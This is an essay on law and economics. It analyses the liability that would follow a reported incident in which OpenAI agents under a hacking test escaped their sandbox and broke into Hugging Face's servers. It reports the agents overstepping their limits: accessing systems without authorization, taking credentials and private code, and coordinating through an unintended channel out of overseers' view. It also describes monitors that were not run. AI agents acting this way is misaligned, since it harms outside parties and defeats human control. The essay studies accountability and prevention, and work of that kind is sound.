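Before releasing a model, OpenAI measures how well it can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software. The company switches off some of its usual safeguards for these tests, because a model that refuses dangerous requests would appear less capable than it is. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

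According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some looked for the answers elsewhere. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into Hugging Face's live systems, ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. Along the way, the agents used accounts or applications belonging to customers of at least two other companies.

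Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, then told Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office.

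OpenAI shut down the last copy of the research model 64 days after the first warning sign, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not intended, and 700 of them took part in the intrusion. The table lists the warnings that came before the intrusion.

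| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the work |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the hacking test | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses, then resumed testing on July 7 |

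### A request, a lawsuit and several inquiries

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million in computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defenses. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. Delangue had also praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation.

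The first lawsuit came from an outside nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law, which prohibits knowingly entering a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. It seeks an order against further unauthorized access, but not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

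The suit's main difficulty is the word "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knew they had no permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness. The first allegation has some support in OpenAI's logs, where one agent reasoned that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", but whether a court can treat a model's reasoning as its developer's knowledge is an open question. The second allegation raises a problem like the one in *Studco*. OpenAI's staff read the June alert, unlike the credit union's staff, but nothing published shows that any of them knew before July 20 that the company's own agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

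LASST would have had trouble suing for negligence because its own loss was the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the intrusion. That loss is at least as remote as the factory workers' lost wages in the case that *Dittman* distinguished. The Unfair Competition Law more readily allows suits over this kind of loss. In 2023, California's supreme court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under it on the basis of diverted staff time.

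LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an order will push the whole industry to change how it develops models. An order that merely prohibited "knowingly" entering other people's systems would do little, since it would not specify any precaution for OpenAI to take. No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted as AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central rule, under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to unpredictable systems.

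Under AB 316, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents, rather than the company, broke into Hugging Face. A plaintiff must still prove each element of the claim, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability, for instance by arguing that no careful company would have expected the agents to break in.

A US Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida have also opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. MLex (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after joining 14 other Republican attorneys general in asking the company to preserve documents.

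Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14. They mainly allege that the company overstated the safety of its products, especially for children. The suits also cite the intrusion, and Iowa's has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November, four nonprofits sued five AI companies, and their complaint opens with an account of the intrusion (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). None of these cases would settle whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation.

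### Duty to a stranger

Hugging Face could itself sue under the computer-access laws. California's law lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking it after a break-in, but only if the defendant acted knowingly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and Alston & Bird (2026) suggests that intent is a complicated question when an agent pursues its assigned goal by methods nobody authorized. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* therefore expect most civil suits over such agents to rest on negligence, which requires neither knowledge nor intent.

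If Hugging Face sued for negligence in California, where OpenAI is based, a court would probably find that OpenAI owed it a duty of care under the general rule against creating unreasonable risks for others. The exception for harm done by someone else fits poorly, since OpenAI trained the agents, chose their task and ran them on its own computers.

Hugging Face was also a foreseeable victim. The agents were looking for material about AI tests, and many developers publish such material on its platform. In May, agents in other OpenAI training runs had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI may have learned this only when it investigated the intrusion, so the May activity is better evidence that the target was predictable than that anyone at OpenAI had predicted it.

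OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. If their contract limited liability or set rules for using the platform, a court would have to decide whether those terms covered an intrusion that did not involve OpenAI's account. Most victims of an escaped agent will have no such contract with its developer.

### Precautions available in July 2026

A court would judge OpenAI by what a careful developer would have done at the time. The strongest evidence of breach is the decision to resume testing on July 7. Staff had known since June 27 that agents were misusing the test environment, and since July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal service. Under the Hand formula, each warning raised the probability of harm (P), while the burden of waiting (B) was a delay in measuring a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

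OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous behavior. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents' work, but not on these tests, roughly as if a tug company had put radios on most of its boats. The company later concluded that its monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The purpose of the test does not explain the omission, because a monitor that only watches would not distort a measurement of hacking ability the way a safeguard that blocks hacking would.

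Stricter isolation was a third option, and OpenAI has since adopted it. California, like the federal courts, generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, so Hugging Face could not rely on that change alone. Hugging Face could cite the change if OpenAI argued that stricter isolation had not been feasible in July.

Evidence of industry custom would probably help OpenAI. Shortly after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during similar tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems in testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If three leading developers all failed to contain their agents, OpenAI's precautions may have been typical.

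Under *Hooper*, a court could find that all three had lagged. It could also look beyond the weakness they shared, because continuing a test after repeated warnings is a decision about one risk rather than an industry practice. Very little public evidence shows how other developers responded to similar warnings before July.

### Causation and loss

OpenAI's decision to resume the tests gives Hugging Face its simplest argument on causation. If OpenAI had kept them suspended, the agents taking them could not have entered Hugging Face's systems four days later.

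The missing monitors are harder to connect to the harm. On June 27, responders received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue. Hugging Face would have to persuade a jury that another alert in July would have led to a different decision. It could point out that the monitors would have shown the agents' reasoning, which was much more alarming than unusual network traffic.

OpenAI could also argue that the chain of events was too strange to foresee. This argument is weak if only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, because a hacking test carries an obvious risk that the agents will hack systems outside the test. OpenAI might do better by blaming weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security. In California, that would reduce compensation in proportion to Hugging Face's share of fault but would not defeat the claim.

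Damages could be the weakest element. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face has not reported any destroyed equipment. Its losses were probably staff time, outside help and the cost of replacing credentials and rebuilding systems. The economic-loss rule could therefore bar the claim unless the court followed reasoning like *Dittman*'s or treated the compromised systems as damaged property.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

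Much of the legal scholarship on AI rejects negligence in favor of strict liability, products liability or rules that treat a model like an employee. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it is flexible enough to cover everything a developer does with a general-purpose model. The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates this flexibility. Products liability is hard to apply when a company uses a model only internally, since it has not sold or released anything, while a negligence claim can cover careless testing as well as careless releases. His proposal to cover economic injury when a model's conduct resembles serious wrongdoing would also help Hugging Face recover its losses, since breaking into another company's servers is a crime when a person does it.

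The malfunction doctrine comes from products liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the dealer, the buyer can often take the case to a jury without identifying the defect, because new brakes don't normally fail. Ramakrishnan would apply a similar rule to negligence when a model does something that closely resembles a crime or intentional tort, or that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The plaintiff could then reach the jury without further evidence of breach, though the jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

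Negligence law already allows a similar inference when an accident would not ordinarily happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled its cause. A developer could resist that inference by arguing that the other companies' incidents suggest agents escape even from careful developers. That argument would not keep a case from the jury under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, which depends on what the model did, not on how often careful companies have accidents.

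Hugging Face hardly needs the doctrine, because OpenAI has published much of the evidence of breach. The doctrine would matter more to a small business that finds its files gone and traces the agent to a developer that has disclosed nothing. Only the developer would have the logs and know which warnings its staff received.

Jurors who hear that a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it may assume that its developer was careless. Developers would then settle claims they might deserve to win, and negligence would work much like strict liability. This risk seems acceptable when the developer controls nearly all the evidence, since it can produce its records and explain its decisions. The doctrine is harder to justify when a customer or a malicious user has directed the model.

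Ramakrishnan doesn't think any liability rule is enough. Developers are often the only ones who can discover new risks, and the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing what they find. OpenAI's own publications contain most of the evidence that Hugging Face would use against it. He concludes that the US urgently needs advance regulation, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure developers look for these risks.

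### OpenAI's likely defense

OpenAI would probably argue first that measuring what a model can do without safeguards helps it decide which safeguards the public version needs, and that a rule that made such tests too risky could leave the public less safe. The company had tested its isolation measures and says it set them according to the threat as it understood it at the time. The agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

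OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization, and describes its causes as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". After the July 5 compromise, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the software's maker before resuming. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand at the time how extensively the agents were communicating.

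Some of this is persuasive, since a company isn't careless for failing to fix a flaw it had no reasonable way of discovering. But ignorance among its leaders is a poor defense, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have known, and other OpenAI employees had seen unauthorized internet access in May. Nguyen and colleagues see the intrusion as a series of ordinary operational failures and think that calling the agents "rogue" helps the company avoid responsibility. They are right that a court can assess the decision to resume testing without a theory of why models misbehave. They go too far in suggesting that the whole sequence was foreseeable, since OpenAI's staff did not have the full timeline that investigators later assembled.

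The finding about the monitors is also weaker than it looks because OpenAI based it on the monitoring system it used in August, which it had improved with the benefit of hindsight. The July version might have missed the agents' behavior.

OpenAI's lawyers would have more trouble with the company's own words. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day used "should" instead of "could". A jury might read "should" as an admission of carelessness, although a company can recognize in hindsight that it ought to have acted sooner without having been unreasonable at the time.

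### Facts a court would need

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the models' behavior independently. Their investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the public record on breach still depends mainly on the company's own reports. To decide a negligence claim, a court would need to know:

- what the June 27 responders knew about the unauthorized internet access in May, and whether OpenAI had written rules for stopping a test;
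- who approved the restart on July 7, and what risks they considered;
- whether the monitors available in early July would have detected the agents, what it would have cost to run them on these tests, and why OpenAI had not done so;
- how Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers isolated and monitored similar tests at the time;
- whether OpenAI could have cut off all internet access without spoiling the test;
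- what Hugging Face spent on its response, what business it lost, and whether its own security was reasonable.

The attorneys general and the FTC can demand many of these records but may never publish them. Hugging Face could get them through a lawsuit, and under California's time limits it probably has until at least July 2028 to file one.

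## What each liability rule rewards

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion would judge a decision that OpenAI has already made. Economists who study accident law ask what a company would decide beforehand if it knew which liability rule applied. They usually assume that the company adds up its own costs at each level of care, including any damages, and picks the level with the lowest total. Real companies also worry about customers and reputation, but the assumption makes it possible to compare the rules with simple arithmetic.

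Suppose a developer tests agents that could escape and do $100 million of harm to strangers. The developer can do nothing, follow a published checklist or buy strong security. The figures are invented. Expected harm is the yearly risk of such an escape multiplied by $100 million.

| Option | Yearly cost of care | Yearly risk of an escape | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
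| Checklist | $2m | 6% | $6m | $8m |
| Strong security | $5m | 2% | $2m | $7m |

Strong security is best for the developer and its potential victims taken together, because it has the lowest total of security spending and harm. It also passes the Hand formula, since it costs $3 million more than the checklist and prevents $4 million more in harm.

### The developer's bill under three rules

This comparison assumes for now that victims always identify the developer, sue and collect in full. Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for all the harm. Under a negligence rule whose standard is strong security, it pays for harm only if it falls short of that standard. Under a safe harbor for the checklist, it pays for harm only if it does less than the checklist.

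| Rule | Developer's bill with no care | With the checklist | With strong security | Cheapest for the developer | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10m | $8m | $7m | Strong security | $0 |
| Negligence, standard set at strong security | $10m | $8m | $5m | Strong security | $2m |
| Safe harbor for the checklist | $10m | $2m | $5m | Checklist | $6m |

Strict liability and a well-set negligence standard lead to the same precautions and differ only in who bears the remaining $2 million. The safe harbor saves the developer $3 million compared with negligence, but costs victims $4 million.

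The rules also affect how much testing the developer does, a point that goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the tests earn the developer $6 million a year before security costs. Even with strong security they cost $7 million in total, so they are not worth running unless they also benefit other people. Under strict liability the developer would lose $1 million and stop testing. It would continue under the other two rules, keeping $1 million under negligence and $4 million under the safe harbor. If the tests also brought other people $4 million of benefits, they would be worth running, but strict liability would still stop them. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence rests partly on benefits of this kind.

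### When the risk doubles

If the developer's next model is twice as likely to escape at every level of precaution, the totals rise to $20 million with no care, $14 million with the checklist and $9 million with strong security. The gap between the checklist and the best choice grows from $1 million to $5 million.

Under strict liability or negligence, the developer still buys strong security and has more reason to do so. Under the safe harbor, its cost stays at $2 million, so it still follows the checklist. The victims' expected loss doubles to $12 million, and the developer pays none of the increase.

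### Vague standards

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows exactly what a court would require. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an FTC economics working paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that a vague standard such as "reasonable" care can lead companies to take too little care or too much.

Suppose the original risks apply, but a court would find the checklist careless only 40 percent of the time and would always accept strong security. The checklist then costs the developer, on average, $2 million plus 40 percent of $6 million, or $4.4 million. Strong security costs $5 million, so the developer risks liability and chooses the checklist.

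A developer may take too much care when a little extra spending makes a court much less likely to find it careless. Suppose additional monitoring costs $500,000 and reduces the risk of a $100 million loss only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. It averts $200,000 of expected harm, so it is a waste of money. But if a court would find strong security careless 30 percent of the time and would never fault a developer that also had the monitoring, the monitoring saves the developer $600,000 in expected damages, so the developer will buy it.

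This second result depends on how courts calculate damages. A developer that only just misses the standard may have to pay for the whole accident. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which it would pay only for the additional harm caused by its shortfall, and find that companies would never take too much care but would often take too little. The checklist adds $4 million in expected harm to the $2 million that would remain under strong security. If a court would fault the checklist 70 percent of the time, the checklist costs the developer $6.2 million under the first rule and $4.8 million under the second. Strong security is cheaper only under the first rule. In practice nobody could tell whether strong security would have stopped a particular escape, so a court would probably award full damages or none.

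Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, proved more generally that companies take too little care when they are very unsure of the standard and too much when they are only slightly unsure. The paper uses genetic engineering, then a new technology, as its example of great uncertainty, and driving as its example of a settled standard. Agent testing in 2026 is much closer to the genetic engineering example.

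### A legal minimum without a shield

Kolstad and colleagues suggest adding a compulsory minimum where uncertainty leads to too little care, and keeping negligence liability above it. Suppose the developer sees a 30 percent chance that a court would require no care, a 30 percent chance that it would require only the checklist and a 40 percent chance that it would require strong security. The expected cost to the developer is $7 million for doing nothing, $4.4 million for the checklist and $5 million for strong security, so it follows the checklist.

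If a legislature makes the checklist compulsory, the developer knows that a court won't accept less, and the chance that the court will demand strong security rises to four in seven. Doing only the checklist now has an expected cost of about $5.4 million, so the developer buys strong security. The same checklist therefore leads the developer to buy strong security when it is a legal minimum, but to do no more than comply when it is a safe harbor.

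Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the minimum should be lower than the best level of care, since the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to do more than the minimum. Their result depends on how companies interpret the minimum. They assume that a company unsure what level of care courts will require rules out levels below the minimum and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If a developer instead believed that courts would treat the minimum as good enough, it would have no reason to do more. A minimum can also make things worse where companies already take too much care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the argument needed an additional, mild assumption.

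Anthropic's proposals to Congress and Illinois's new safety law both have this structure.

### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company with only $30 million will treat a $100 million judgment like one for $30 million, because it cannot pay the rest. At the original risks, strict liability then costs the developer an expected $3 million with no care, $3.8 million with the checklist and $5.6 million with strong security. Taking no care is therefore cheapest for the developer, even though it is the worst choice overall.

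Shavell also proved that negligence leads some companies to take full care when they have too little money for strict liability to have that effect. This is because a company that meets the negligence standard is no longer liable, whereas under strict liability more care only makes an accident less likely. The table shows the cheapest choice for developers of different sizes.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, standard set at strong security | Safe harbor for the checklist |
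|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | No care | No care | Checklist |
| $60m | Checklist | Strong security | Checklist |
| $100m or more | Strong security | Strong security | Checklist |

The safe harbor does best in the first row. A developer with $30 million would pay $2 million for the checklist to avoid an expected $3 million in damages, but it would take no care under either of the other rules. This is the best argument that a safe harbor helps laggards. But the same safe harbor leads a company with $100 million or more to do less than it otherwise would, which suggests limiting the protection to small companies, as Texas did for data breaches.

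The possibility that a developer won't be sued weakens liability in the same way. If victims could trace an agent to its developer only 30 percent of the time, even a very rich developer would face the same expected damages as the one with $30 million. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) weighs both problems against the cost of running each system and how much more companies often know about their risks than a regulator does. In a 1983 model, he found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk properly, because regulators lack knowledge and some companies escape suit or cannot pay.

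Leading AI developers have far more than $30 million, but they could also do far more than $100 million of harm. If every figure in the example were 1,000 times larger, a company with $30 billion would face a possible loss of $100 billion and make the same choice. For comparison, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests punitive damages as a remedy. Adding them to a judgment that already bankrupts the developer would achieve nothing, so courts would have to award them after smaller accidents that the developer could pay for. Connecticut's and Texas's data-breach safe harbors block punitive damages.

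### Certainty and disclosure

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer 2009) makes the best economic case for safe harbors. The risk of a mistaken verdict discourages innovation that benefits people other than the innovator. Suppose a developer is considering the tests that earn it $6 million and bring others $4 million. If courts wrongly found strong security careless more than half the time, the developer's bill would exceed $6 million and it would abandon the tests, even though they were worth $3 million more than they cost. A safe harbor for strong security would keep its bill at $5 million. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would let compliance block lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce penalties in others.

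This argument supports protection for taking the best level of care, not for completing the checklist. But someone must know that level beforehand, so lawmakers may be tempted to ask for documents instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for audits and disclosure. Immunity could address Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits stops developers from looking for risks. But a legislature can also order disclosure, as Illinois did, without asking victims to give anything up.

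Haykel's "net" is a no-fault fund that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. It would pay them faster than a lawsuit could. But if developers financed it with a flat levy, each would pay the same regardless of its precautions, so taking no care would again be the cheapest choice.

A cap on damages is a compromise. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the nuclear industry pays after an accident, as a way to encourage strict safety standards. In the example, an unconditional cap of $30 million would make every developer behave like the poor one. If the cap applied only to developers with strong security, and the rest were strictly liable for all damages, strong security would cost $5.6 million and the checklist still $8 million. An escape would then leave victims with $70 million in uncompensated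 losses, but escapes would be as rare as under full liability.

### Paper compliance and lobbying

The example assumes that the checklist works. US law rewards internal compliance programs with reduced liability, but the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programs deter misconduct, and argues that many are largely window dressing. If a developer completed the checklist without changing its practices, and the risk fell only to 9 percent, the total cost would be $11 million, more than if it had taken no care. The developer would still pay only $2 million, so it would have no reason to find out whether the checklist reduced the risk.

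A safe harbor also gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker conditions. Lowering its conditions from strong security to the checklist would save the developer $3 million a year and cost victims $4 million, or $8 million if the risks doubled. The developer knows what it would gain, but future victims don't know they will be harmed, so they are unlikely to hire anyone to argue for a higher standard.

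Companies also value clarity, which gives lawmakers some bargaining power. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a vaguer standard makes a regulator more likely to object, while a company gains nothing by far exceeding the standard. Large companies therefore sometimes accept stricter rules if they are clear. If a developer expected courts to fault strong security 30 percent of the time, a safe harbor for strong security would save it $600,000, and it should be willing to spend up to that amount on audits or other conditions.

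### The victim's own care

Potential victims can sometimes reduce the harm too. Suppose a company that hosts other people's data could spend $300,000 a year on defenses that would cut the damage from an escape by $20 million. If the chance of an escape is 2 percent a year, the defenses avert $400,000 of expected harm annually and are worth buying. Under negligence the host would buy them, because it bears the loss when the developer has been careful. Under strict liability with full compensation, it has no financial reason to buy them. California's practice of reducing compensation by the victim's share of fault would restore some of the incentive.

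Under the checklist safe harbor, the risk is 6 percent and the same defenses avert $1.2 million, so the host would pay up to four times as much for them. The host's extra care is partly an advantage, but it can only limit the damage from an escape that the developer could prevent. A bank's customer can guard its own passwords, but a home computer's owner has no comparable control over an agent test run by an unknown company.

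Compensation never fully makes up for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence alone works badly in such cases when victims can change their exposure to the risk, and that a regulatory standard set below the negligence standard can help.

### Insurance when insurers can check

If the law required the developer with $30 million to carry $100 million of insurance, the victims would collect in full. The developer would not buy that much voluntarily, because even with strong security a fair premium would be $2 million a year, and $1.4 million of that would cover damages it could not have paid itself.

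The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on what insurers can observe, as Shavell's 1986 paper explains. If the insurer can check the developer's precautions, it will charge $10 million for no care, $6 million for the checklist and $2 million for strong security. Adding the cost of care gives totals of $10 million, $8 million and $7 million, so the developer buys strong security, as it would under strict liability if it could pay the full damages. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. No care is then the cheapest choice, because the insurer keeps any saving from better security.

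Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to be in the second position, because cyber insurers were. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how companies had set up their security, and they set premiums mostly by revenue and industry. They had little evidence about which controls worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes didn't want the details on record. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will learn to price crashes by self-driving cars, which are frequent and visible, but not most harms from AI agents.

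Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and require controls such as multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also test a live AI system cheaply, which was never possible with a nuclear plant. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. In the example, a developer that had to pay a flat $10 million would stop tests that earned only $6 million, but it would take no care over any tests it did run.

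Trout works for a company that sells insurance against AI risks, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. He and the skeptics both want companies to have to report incidents, and both accept that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to improve security. They disagree about whether insurers can keep up with a technology that changes every few months, and nobody yet has the loss data to settle it.

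### What insurers did in 2026

Many insurers chose not to cover the risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harm from companies' general liability policies, according to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). W.R. Berkley's broader exclusion removes coverage under some professional and management policies for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

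Other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most businesses have not checked whether they are covered. New stand-alone policies cover risks such as an AI system's false statements and harm to third parties, but Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, still sees a widening gap between companies' exposure and the protection available. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government help to build the market, since coverage could speed up AI adoption.

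The largest developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic warned investors before its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Its insurance also did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Big companies can insure themselves through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft do. But the subsidiary's money is the parent's money, so this adds little to what victims could collect and doesn't bring in an outsider to check the company's precautions.

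Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring developers to buy coverage, for catastrophes only, from a specialized insurer instead of their own subsidiaries. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters and have a reason to care about their security. His best precedent is nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved far more accurate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000 years. But reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do, and a mutual with four or five members could not spread a very large loss widely.

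Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance without liability would probably not make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Under the checklist safe harbor, for example, a developer that follows the checklist owes victims nothing. Its insurer therefore has almost nothing to pay, and has reason to check only whether the developer completed the checklist.

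## How the meaning of "reasonable" keeps up with capabilities

In the example of the developer that follows a checklist to qualify for a safe harbor, the risk of an escape doubled, but the developer took no further precautions because the checklist had not changed. Any standard of care for AI needs a way to change as models improve. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Way of updating | Speed | Main failure |
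|---|---|---|
| A judge decides after the harm | Three to four years from theft to appeal ruling in *Patco* and *Choice Escrow* | The answer comes late and covers one set of facts |
| Regulators issue guidance | Four, six and ten years between versions for US banks | Old advice stands while attackers improve |
| A law lists a framework and allows a grace period | One year after each revision in Ohio's data-breach law | A company can rely on text that its own publisher has replaced |
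| A certificate expires | On a fixed date | The system can change before the certificate runs out |
| A rule requires the "state of the art" | Continuous | Nobody may know what it requires |

### Bank regulators' advice since 2005

In October 2005, US bank regulators, acting jointly through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), replaced their 2001 advice on online banking with *Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*. They considered a password alone inadequate for high-risk transactions, meaning access to customer information or payments to other people. Where a password was not enough, they wanted banks to add other controls, such as multifactor authentication, which requires two kinds of proof (for example, a password and a token), but they did not endorse any particular technology. eWeek's *Agency Report Pans Passwords* (2005) reported that banks had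 until the end of 2006 to act. The regulators borrowed Article 4A's phrase to warn that standards for a "commercially reasonable" system could change, and asked banks to keep reviewing theirs.

Many banks responded by storing a small file on the customer's computer to recognize it later, or by asking for facts such as a mother's maiden name. By June 2011 the regulators thought that controls adopted under the 2005 advice had become less effective. Thieves could copy the file to their own machines and find the answers online. Some malware could steal a one-time token code and use it within the 30 to 60 seconds before it expired.

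In its *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, FFIEC stopped treating simple device recognition and basic challenge questions as effective primary controls. Banks had to review their risks at least once a year, watch for unusual payments and put stricter controls on administrators' accounts. They had about six months to comply, according to FDIC's *FFIEC Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2011). Fourteen years after the advice on administrators, someone used administrative access to switch off Hegira Health's requirement for a second approval.

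In August 2021 the regulators replaced both documents with the FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. It extended the advice to employees, outside suppliers and automated systems, and concluded that a password was inadequate for high-risk users even with other layers of security. But the regulators wrote that the guidance did not "establish a compliance standard".

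The regulators had an advantage because they could study thefts at many banks. In 2011 they reported that monitoring for unusual payments could have prevented many of the frauds they had reviewed. An agency that received every AI developer's incident reports could learn in the same way. But the regulators were slow to respond to new attacks. Thieves robbed Patco in 2009 by getting past challenge questions, which the regulators continued to endorse until 2011.

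Fryzel (2011), in *The FFIEC's Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, asked whether courts would treat the new advice as a legal minimum. *Choice Escrow* suggests that courts will use such guidance as evidence but may not accept it once it is out of date. A judge need not wait for a revision, because the question is what was reasonable on the day of the theft. But everyone else learns the answer years later. If a suit over the Hugging Face intrusion took as long as the two bank cases, an appeals court would rule in 2029 or 2030 on tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026.

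### The pace of AI in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A month later, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their test environment.

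Only two months separated the restricted model from the public one. Even with the annual reviews that bank regulators introduced in 2011, the whole change could have happened between one review and the next.

### A framework with a one-year grace period

Suppose a state gives AI developers a defense like Ohio's, tied to a published risk framework. The publisher releases a draft in June 2026 and the final version on December 5, 2026, and plans to revise it every three years. NIST took about six months to turn the public draft of its latest cybersecurity framework into a final version. Suppose also that a developer releases a stronger model every three months, a longer interval than the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

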